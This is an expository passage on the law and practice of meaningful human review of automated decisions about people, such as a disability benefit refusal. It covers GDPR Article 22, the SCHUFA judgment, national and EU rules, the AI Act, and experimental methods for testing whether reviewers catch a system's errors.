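The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a disability benefit clearly does. The article covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. It also covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as a person's health, reliability or work performance, for example by producing a score that predicts whether the van driver will recover.

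Article 22 is worded as a right, but people do not have to invoke it for it to apply. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, the SCHUFA judgment), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards. A public authority can seldom use the first two exceptions, according to *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent to the country's tax administration. It therefore usually needs a law that authorises the decision.

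The Court held that the safeguards in that law must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. Dutch legislation allows authorities to automate some decisions but leaves them to arrange the safeguards themselves. The Dutch regulator considers this insufficient, because Article 22 gives that task to the legislature. Each automated process therefore needs checking to see whether general administrative law already protects people well enough.

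The law further restricts automating the van driver's claim because her medical certificates are health data. A solely automated decision may use such data only if she explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. An authority could more easily automate decisions on a student grant that depends on age and income.

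Article 22 does not apply if an official meaningfully reviews the claim before the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. If the authority lawfully automates the decision, the claimant can ask an official to review it afterwards. But offering this review does not make an unlawful automated refusal lawful, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reminded the tax administration.

Under EU guidelines, an authority cannot avoid the prohibition by adding an official who approves everything. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' rule that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The Spanish regulator, AEPD, repeats their example in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles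 without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU is amending the GDPR. By late October 2026 the member states had only agreed on their negotiating position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

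### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad explanation of how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

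Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision, even if a different organisation decided whether to grant the loan.

The Court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on what the banks did with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers whose scores were too low "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it and it plays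 a determining role in granting credit.

The Court reasoned that people in OQ's position would otherwise lose their protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A company could then avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

The judgment made credit scores subject to the prohibition and its exceptions, but did not ban them. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation. The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks relied heavily on the score, and did not investigate how bank staff made their decisions. The judgment therefore sets no threshold, such as 90 or 99 per cent, above which reliance becomes too strong.

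### A benefits office that nearly always follows its score

Suppose an office decides 1,000 disability claims, and its system recommends refusing everyone with a score above 70:

| | Officials refuse | Officials grant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims scoring above 70 | 194 | 6 |
| 800 claims scoring 70 or below | 200 | 600 |

The officials refused 97 per cent of the people with high scores. Those people seem to be in much the same position as OQ, who could expect a refusal once her score was too low. The office might say that officials exercise independent judgement because they departed from the system's recommendation in 206 cases, about one in five. But careful thought about claimants with lower scores would not help the van driver, whose score was 71.

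Unlike in OQ's case, the benefits office both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it cannot claim that another organisation holds the explanation. The Court stressed that SCHUFA involved three parties, and an authority could argue that the judgment closes a gap that does not exist in its own office. However, the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties. According to a paper published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the judgment covers any case in which the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a person takes the final decision.

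An Austrian administrative court applied the judgment to a public authority, the employment service, in a 2023 case about software that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work. It held that such a prediction could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how counsellors treated a jobseeker. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the court also required the service to train and instruct its staff not to adopt the results uncritically.

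Even so, a refusal rate of 97 per cent does not prove that the score determines the outcome. Officials might read every file, reach their own view and agree with the system about 194 of the 200 people. The Dutch regulator holds that meaningful intervention between the score and its consequences takes a decision outside Article 22 by definition. This is compatible with the Court's judgment if "draws strongly" refers to the score's influence on officials rather than how often they agree with it.

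The office could look for that influence by comparing claims just above and just below the cut-off. If officials refuse 97 per cent of people who score 71 but only 40 per cent of people with similar files who score 70, the recommendation is probably determining many outcomes. It probably is not if the two refusal rates are about the same. The Allegheny fault gave researchers a similar comparison. No court has adopted this comparison as the legal test, but it would be better evidence than the agreement rate alone.

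If the score does determine the refusals, the officials' approvals would not keep the decisions outside Article 22. The office would need a law that authorises automated refusals, permits the use of health data for them, and provides safeguards. Without such a law, the refusals would be unlawful even if every score were accurate.

### The Dutch criteria

The Dutch regulator has described meaningful intervention in more detail than the EU guidelines. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the regulator consulted on draft guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance keeps the draft's four parts: people, technology, process and governance. It requires that reviewers have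 real authority to override and manageable workloads, and that monitoring include override rates. The guidance interprets the law but is not binding legislation.

In August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the guidance to the tax administration. It requires that an employee have access to all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person affected can add, and be able to take individual circumstances into account. The employee must also be competent to decide, which requires training and at least a general understanding of how the system produces its output. Finally, the employee must be able to go against the system, do so when necessary, and not accept its output too quickly.

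In the van driver's claim, an official who sees only the score and a summary lacks relevant data, because the surgeon's letter is in the file. If she has the file but does not know that the score predicts recovery in two years, she may mistake it for a judgement about whether the van driver can work now. If she understands the file and the score but never departs from a recommendation, she has the means to intervene but does not use them.

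The draft gives an example of a reviewer who has formal authority but cannot use it. A manager receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the alert in the system. The draft also cites the Polish job centres, where counsellors could change a profile but feared having to explain why. It recommends that organisations not punish reviewers for honest mistakes but still check the quality of reviews.

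The regulator told the tax administration that a decision may also count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the employee. If an official has time to read only some of her files, the law would probably treat her decisions on those files differently from the rest, even though every letter carries her name. The draft sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision, so an authority cannot show compliance just by setting a limit of 40 claims a day.

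The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, shows how little an authority may know about its own reviews. It had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases, the oldest dating from 1994 or 1995. By its own account, people intervened in more than three quarters of the tools and did not intervene in almost 15 per cent, while for a few it did not know. The regulator told it to find out whether the existing intervention was meaningful and, for tools without any, whether the automated decisions had significant effects. In its response, the administration lists among the regulator's serious concerns that it sometimes lacked meaningful intervention or could not yet demonstrate it.

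The regulator accepts that selecting someone for a light, routine check does not usually affect them significantly, even if the check takes time or makes an error more likely to come to light. Selection can be significant if it has further consequences for the person. For example, an authority might share the list of risky taxpayers with other agencies, or one correction might lead to checks every year. The regulator mentions chronically ill and disabled people with low incomes and large deductions for medical costs, whom a tool could select repeatedly. This is relevant to the multi-stage profiling that Binns and Veale describe, because careful review of each tax return would not remove the burden of repeated selection.

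### Automated decisions in French administration

France has used the GDPR's exception to let authorities automate individual administrative decisions under certain conditions. Article 47 of its data protection law, the *Loi Informatique et Libertés*, requires the authority to tell the person explicitly that it used an algorithm, and a decision without this notice is void. The authority must also control the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them.

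This permission excludes health data and other sensitive data, so a French authority could not use it to refuse the van driver automatically on the basis of her medical certificates. The authority could use it to decide on an allowance that depends only on income and family size, but could not decide an administrative appeal against that decision by automated means alone.

In 2018 France's constitutional court, the *Conseil constitutionnel*, also ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A model that updated itself every night from the latest refusals would fail this test, even if it were more accurate than a fixed one.

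For the decisions France allows authorities to automate, the law requires that the authority be able to explain the decision and that a person be involved in any appeal. It does not require an official to review the claim beforehand. This is more honest than having someone click through every case, but it helps only those who appeal, and many people with good grounds do not.

### What the AI Act requires

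The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The Act generally does not cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people. A fixed-rule system that refuses a claim because the claimant has too few years of contributions can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR but outside the AI Act.

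Article 14 of the Act requires the company or authority that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. The system's design and accompanying information must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

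Article 26 also requires the authority that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provisions mostly concern whether officials are able to intervene. An authority can breach them before any claimant receives a wrong decision, for instance by giving officials no way to reverse a recommendation. But it might comply with the provisions even though a well-trained official approved the van driver's refusal without opening her file. Under the GDPR, that refusal could still count as solely automated.

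The Act's reference to automation bias may achieve little on its own. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew the aid could be wrong and still missed its errors. Green doubts that people can perform the oversight such policies require. A warning would help more if it changed what officials do, for example by leading them to open the surgeon's letter. The European Data Protection Supervisor set out practical safeguards for oversight in September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

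These duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its October 2026 update. One reason was that the European standards organisations had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some claimants may wait longer. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

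### Britain and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU regulators had used the same words to interpret the old rule. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but anyone deciding whether it is must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count.

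The Act is more permissive about what an authority may automate. It generally allows an authority to make significant decisions without an official if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter rules still apply to health data and other sensitive data, so it would still matter whether an official had meaningfully considered the van driver's claim. If a claim used no such data, the authority could acknowledge that the decision was automated and provide the safeguards. British social security law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

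The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, addressed token review in its guidance on AI, first published in 2020. It said reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the system, and should weigh the system's output against other factors. These requirements cover the official's conduct as well as her powers, much like the Dutch criteria.

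Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments, classifies systems by the consequences of the decisions they make or assist. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system in one of four levels. These range from level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual.

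At levels I and II, the system may decide without an official's direct involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. A refusal that left the van driver without income for months might well belong at level III, which covers decisions whose effects are ongoing and difficult to reverse. The department would also have to train staff to review and explain the system's output.

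An advantage of the Canadian approach is that peer review, notice, explanation and other duties apply whether or not an official takes part. Its weakness is that requiring a person to make the final decision does not by itself determine how much care she must take. A department could have an official sign each refusal at the required point but give her only four minutes to review each file.

### The dispute over Homeland Security tools

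Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) lists some of the safeguards: an impact assessment, adequate staff training, an opportunity to appeal and a way for the public to give feedback. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

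The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI tools. The memorandum presumes some of them to be high-impact because they could harm people's rights or safety, but DHS declined to classify several of these as high-impact. It argued that it does not fully rely on their output to make decisions or act. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole, because an agency can always point out that a person made the final decision.

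The memorandum's wording partly supports this criticism. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision could have more than one. If an official based a refusal on both a score of 71 and a medical certificate, the score could still be one of the principal bases. By arguing that it does not rely *fully* on a tool, the department seems to apply a narrower definition than the memorandum's.

One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower at the border. Software made by Anduril examines camera images, judges whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. DHS says the tool "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

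DHS could reasonably answer that an arrest depends on what agents find when they arrive, and that an alert alone has no legal effect. But the memorandum also covers actions that significantly affect rights or safety, which could include sending armed agents to confront someone. Nobody reviews the places where the software raises no alarm. The Dutch question about selecting people for checks is similar, but an encounter with armed border agents is much harder to dismiss as a minor inconvenience than a routine check of a tax return.

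Froude also argues more broadly that people cannot review an AI output independently because they cannot "unsee" it. This stretches the memorandum too far. An output may influence an official slightly without becoming a principal basis for her decision, and Froude's argument would make almost every tool that informs a decision high-impact. The Douglas County caseworkers usually dismissed scores they disagreed with, which shows that the influence can be weak.

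The department's position also has a more practical problem. If an agency classifies a tool as lower-risk because of human review, it no longer has to meet the requirements that could make the review effective, such as training the reviewers, or assess the tool's effects on people's rights. The classification depends on the quality of the review, but the agency doesn't have to demonstrate that quality. The Canadian directive avoids this circularity by classifying a system according to its effects.

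### The same refusal under different rules

The differences are clearer if the two officials from the start of this section handle the van driver's refusal. One has enough time, training and authority but approves it without reading it. The other reads the whole file and thinks the refusal is wrong, but her manager does not let her change it.

| Rules | Approves unread, though she could change it | Reads the file, but may not change it |
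|---|---|---|
| GDPR and EU guidelines | Probably solely automated | Solely automated, because she lacks authority |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Duties on design and staffing may still be met | Breach of the duty to give overseers authority |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Probably no meaningful involvement | Probably no meaningful involvement |
| Canada's directive, level III or IV | Requirement for a human decision formally met | Not met, because she does not make the final decision |
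| US memorandum | High-impact if the score is a principal basis | High-impact if the score is a principal basis |

An official who lacks authority is easier to identify than one who fails to consider a claim. A written instruction or a missing button on the screen may be enough to prove that she could not change the outcome. That limit affects every claim she handles, whereas a failure to consider a claim is specific to that claim. The van driver receives the same signed letter whether the official spent half an hour on the file or five seconds, and the authority's records may show only when the official clicked "approve". A log could show that the official never opened the surgeon's letter, which would be strong evidence against the authority, but it could not show that she read a letter she had opened.

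## How to design and test human review

An agency can give an official time, authority and the whole file and still not know whether she catches the system's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green objects that the rules assume she does. He collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. The rest call for officials to keep their discretion or to provide "meaningful" oversight. Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

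Green thinks this does more harm than leaving a gap in the rules. A legislator who distrusts an algorithm may approve it anyway because an official will check each result. If the official can't do that reliably, her presence has made the algorithm easier to adopt without making it safer. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to the greenwashing of polluting products. They suggest asking how the person affects the decision and what evidence there is for that effect.

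### Proof before adoption

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm in two stages. It would first write a report showing that the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the others, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that need little discretion. Officials should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, they should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. The van driver's claim needs a lot of discretion, so the agency would need such research to use even a good risk score.

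The report would also have to show that officials can oversee the algorithm. Green proposes to test this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and to keep monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could reject it. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

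Some field evidence suggests that officials do better than Green allows. In Allegheny County, call workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. Green mentions this finding in half a sentence and counters it with another study. The Colorado teams that saw a score probably did at least as well as a rule based on the score alone. But about 90 per cent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Green's general pessimism goes too far, since officials can clearly oversee some systems in some offices. Still, the differences between offices are a good reason to accept the remedy, because an authority can't assume that its own staff will resemble Allegheny's call workers rather than the judges.

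The laboratory tests are the weaker part of the proposal. Allegheny's workers could compensate for wrong scores using the caller's report and the county database. An experiment in which members of the public read short case descriptions would have removed both sources, and the county might have rejected an arrangement that worked. Laboratory tests can also overstate how well officials perform, because nobody taking part faces a real workload, such as 60 claims to decide in a day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, which leaves it disconnected from practice. A small randomised trial on real claims, with public approval and a fixed end date, would give better evidence than laboratory tests alone.

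Green also objects that even perfect oversight cannot justify a system with an unjust purpose, and no test result would resolve that objection. If a ministry built a score to find claimants who were unlikely to appeal, officials who corrected all its errors would only make it better at finding them.

### What an official needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that. *Causal power* means she can change the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help. *Self-control* means she can decide on any available action and carry it out. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to do what her role requires.

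The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its practical advice fits them fairly well:

| Condition | In the van driver's claim | Related advice from EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The official can turn the refusal into a grant | Provide clear controls for overriding the system |
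| Epistemic access | She has the surgeon's letter and knows what the score predicts | Allow enough time, explain outputs and train staff on the system's failures |
| Self-control | She is alert enough to notice page 43 and act on it | Limit mental load, provide decent working conditions and check attention from time to time |
| Fitting intentions | She cares more about the right outcome than a quick one | Define the role clearly and relieve pressure to put speed or savings first |

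However, EDPS lists "agency" where Sterz and colleagues list self-control. By agency it means that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate, which is close to causal power. An official might have full permission to override the system and no fear of her manager, but be too tired to take in what she reads. An authority that used only the EDPS list of conditions could miss this problem, although EDPS discusses fatigue and attention elsewhere.

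According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An authority that withholds one of them therefore has little right to blame that person. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a crash than participants who had one.

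Intentions may be the hardest condition to secure, because officials tend to adopt their employer's aims. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Officials in a benefits office that measures success by money saved would probably tend to put savings ahead of fairness too.

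The conditions are deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the decision, so an authority could wrongly believe that it had met all four. The authority also has to say what it wants from its officials. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching better results together than either the official or the system could alone. An official who takes over competently when the software crashes may still miss the errors it makes while running.

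### Judging before seeing the advice

Officials who write down their own view before seeing the system's recommendation have to look at the evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time gave advice with an explanation. Some participants saw the advice at once, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

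| Correct ingredient found | Without AI | Advice shown at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points where the AI was right, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, though that difference could be chance. If the drop is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI is very accurate. With an AI that was wrong on only 5 per cent of questions, forcing would add about 1 point to overall accuracy where the advice was wrong and subtract nearly 5 where it was right.

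The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across designs, the participants who trusted and liked the system most did worse when it was wrong. An authority that chooses a screen by asking staff which they prefer may therefore choose the less protective one.

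The child protection trials suggest another drawback to having officials judge a case before they see the recommendation. Teams in Douglas County, who saw the score only after reaching an assessment, usually dismissed it when it disagreed, whereas teams in the larger Colorado trial saw it earlier and seem to have made better use of it. Judging first protects officials from bad advice, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. An authority could limit this problem by hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of claims until the official has recorded her view. It could then measure how often officials and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other.

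### Explanations and confidence

Explaining the advice has been the most popular remedy, but the results are disappointing. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without an explanation. The average gain from explanations was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a clear benefit or a clear harm. The studies date from before February 2022, so they don't cover systems that can answer an official's questions.

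Wrong advice can become more persuasive when it comes with a reason. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants and did significantly worse when incorrect recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations. It also cites research in which simple explanations reduced over-reliance on advice during difficult tasks. These findings may conflict because some explanations make advice easier to check, while others only make it sound sensible. For example, "Recovery expected: see doctor's letter, page 12" sends the official to the file, where she may also find other relevant evidence, whereas "Recovery expected: age, diagnosis and work history" doesn't direct her to anything she can check.

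Displays of confidence have the same weakness as the routing rules discussed earlier, because a system can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Sterz and colleagues describe a more promising method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The system decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses from the set if it has several. Restricting people's choices in this way made them more accurate in some tasks. The method could help an official choosing among six levels of benefit, but when the only options are to grant or refuse, a set containing both shows only that the system is unsure.

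### Training, reasons and second reviewers

Officials learn to spot errors partly by seeing them. Sterz and colleagues and EDPS both recommend training on real examples of the system's mistakes, and EDPS cites research in which this reduced automation bias. EDPS also recommends telling staff which type of error matters more, such as a wrongful refusal in the van driver's case. Green accepts that training helps but cites evidence that it does not eliminate the bias. The choice of examples probably matters, because absurd summaries only prepare officials for errors they would have noticed anyway. The course should therefore include summaries that read well but omit a letter from the case file.

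Requiring officials to give reasons can help or hinder review. Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both, because an official who expects to explain her decisions may pay more attention, but may also leave a wrong output alone if only overrides require a report. Polish job counsellors worked under such a rule. An authority could instead ask for one sentence of evidence for every refusal, whether or not it follows the system's output. If each sentence took two minutes, 30 refusals would take an hour of an official's day. Green names written justifications and supervisors' approval as practices that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate, so the case for either rests more on reasoning than on research findings.

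Adding a second reviewer looks like a safe choice, but its value depends on how the two work. Suppose each official catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct outputs, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 5% |
| Two officials, either can override | 51% | about 10% |
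| Two officials, both must agree to override | 9% | about 0.3% |

Requiring a supervisor to agree to every override therefore removes most of the protection against errors, unless the supervisor is much better at finding them. The 51 per cent in the middle row is also a best case, because officials who read the same faulty summary will tend to miss the same letter.

EDPS describes two versions of what it calls the four-eyes principle. In one, a colleague reviews the first official's decision. In the other, both officials decide separately without seeing each other's answer, which keeps their judgements more independent but requires two people to do the whole job. EDPS gives no figure for how many more errors either version catches. Two reviewers may also rely on each other. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility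 would be diffused between the overseers.

Officials also need a workable way to use their review time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The study did not measure whether the screens designed in the workshops would help people find more errors. In a benefits office, concentrating on borderline cases could cause officials to miss errors, since a summary that omits the decisive letter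 may make a claim look clear.

### Inserting known errors

An authority can measure how many errors its officials catch by planting errors in the cases they review. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The screener learns at once whether she missed one. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, mainly to keep people alert, but the results also show how well screeners detect threats.

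A benefits office could take closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, change the names, and have the system's summary omit a decisive letter or misstate a date. It would mix them with ordinary claims and block the letters from going out. If officials catch 60 of 200 inserted errors, they have detected 30 per cent. The margin of error follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

*0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.30 ± 0.064*

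The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 24 to 36 per cent. If officials caught 6 of 20, the estimate would be the same but the interval would run from about 15 to 52 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. The formula also assumes the tests are independent. If ten officials each receive 20 errors, and a few of them catch nearly all while the rest catch almost none, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

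The average can hide an important difference between types of error. Those 60 detections might consist of 48 out of 100 visible contradictions and 12 out of 100 omissions. An authority that planted only contradictions would report a detection rate of 48 per cent and would not learn that its officials overlook 88 per cent of omissions, such as a missing surgeon's letter.

A detection rate alone can mislead, because an official who overrode everything would catch every error. The office should therefore also insert correct outputs and measure how often officials override them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates. Gaube and colleagues use the theory to describe oversight, in which a person gathers cues that something is wrong until she has enough evidence to step in. Her results depend on how well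 she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and on how much evidence she demands before acting.

The theory measures these separately. It converts each rate into a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 30 per cent becomes −0.52 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the *z*-score of the detection rate minus the *z*-score of the false override rate. The criterion, *c*, is the average of the two *z*-scores with the sign reversed, so people who are more reluctant to override have a higher *c*.

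| Office | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| West | 60% | 19% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Central | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The west office catches twice as many errors as the east office because its officials override more readily, not because they are better at recognising errors. Telling the east office to "be more critical" would probably make it more like the west office. To become more like the central office, the east office's officials need something that helps them distinguish good outputs from bad, such as time to open the file.

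The effect on claimants depends on how often the system is wrong. If the system gets 150 of 1,000 ordinary claims wrong, the east office would correct 45 of those errors and add about 43 new ones. The west office would correct 90 and add about 162, and the central office would correct 90 and add about 43. If a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment, the office should test the two kinds of override separately and weight the results.

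### What inserted errors miss

Planted errors have to be rare, because officials who find one in every five claims will start looking for them. Suppose an office of 20 officials decides 600 claims a day, and every 50 claims include one planted error and four correct test claims. The office would reach 200 planted errors and 800 correct test claims in 17 working days, and the tests would take up a tenth of its work. Officials should know that the office runs these tests, but not which claims are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful, so a good result holds only while the tests continue.

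A planted claim has no real claimant, so an official who would have phoned the van driver's surgeon can't do so, and the test will underrate her unless a colleague takes the call. An authority can't plant errors it hasn't thought of, so it also needs experienced staff to decide a random sample of real claims afresh, without seeing the system's output. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and covering different groups of people. It warns that such checks usually come after the decision has taken effect and don't protect people outside the sample.

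Everyday records can add to this if an authority reads them together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing it. But even if the two rates matched, officials might have overridden the wrong outputs. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases or report near misses, and whether they could change outcomes.

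### Comparing arrangements over time

Inserting errors shows which ones officials catch, but not whether officials and the system together decide better than either would alone. To test that, an authority needs officials to decide some claims without the system and, ideally, the system to decide others without an official. The law often forbids the latter. The authority can instead record what the system would have recommended, without showing anyone, and compare this with what happened to the claimants. Refused claims will still lack outcomes, so the comparison may give only a range of estimates.

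Trials of this kind usually treat an official's first week with a system as if it were the same as her fiftieth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They define four effects, which an invented example makes clearer. Suppose a benefits office compares four groups of similar officials on 1 July:

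| Experience with the system | Correct decisions on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| See it for the first time that day | 88% |
| Have had it since January | 83% |
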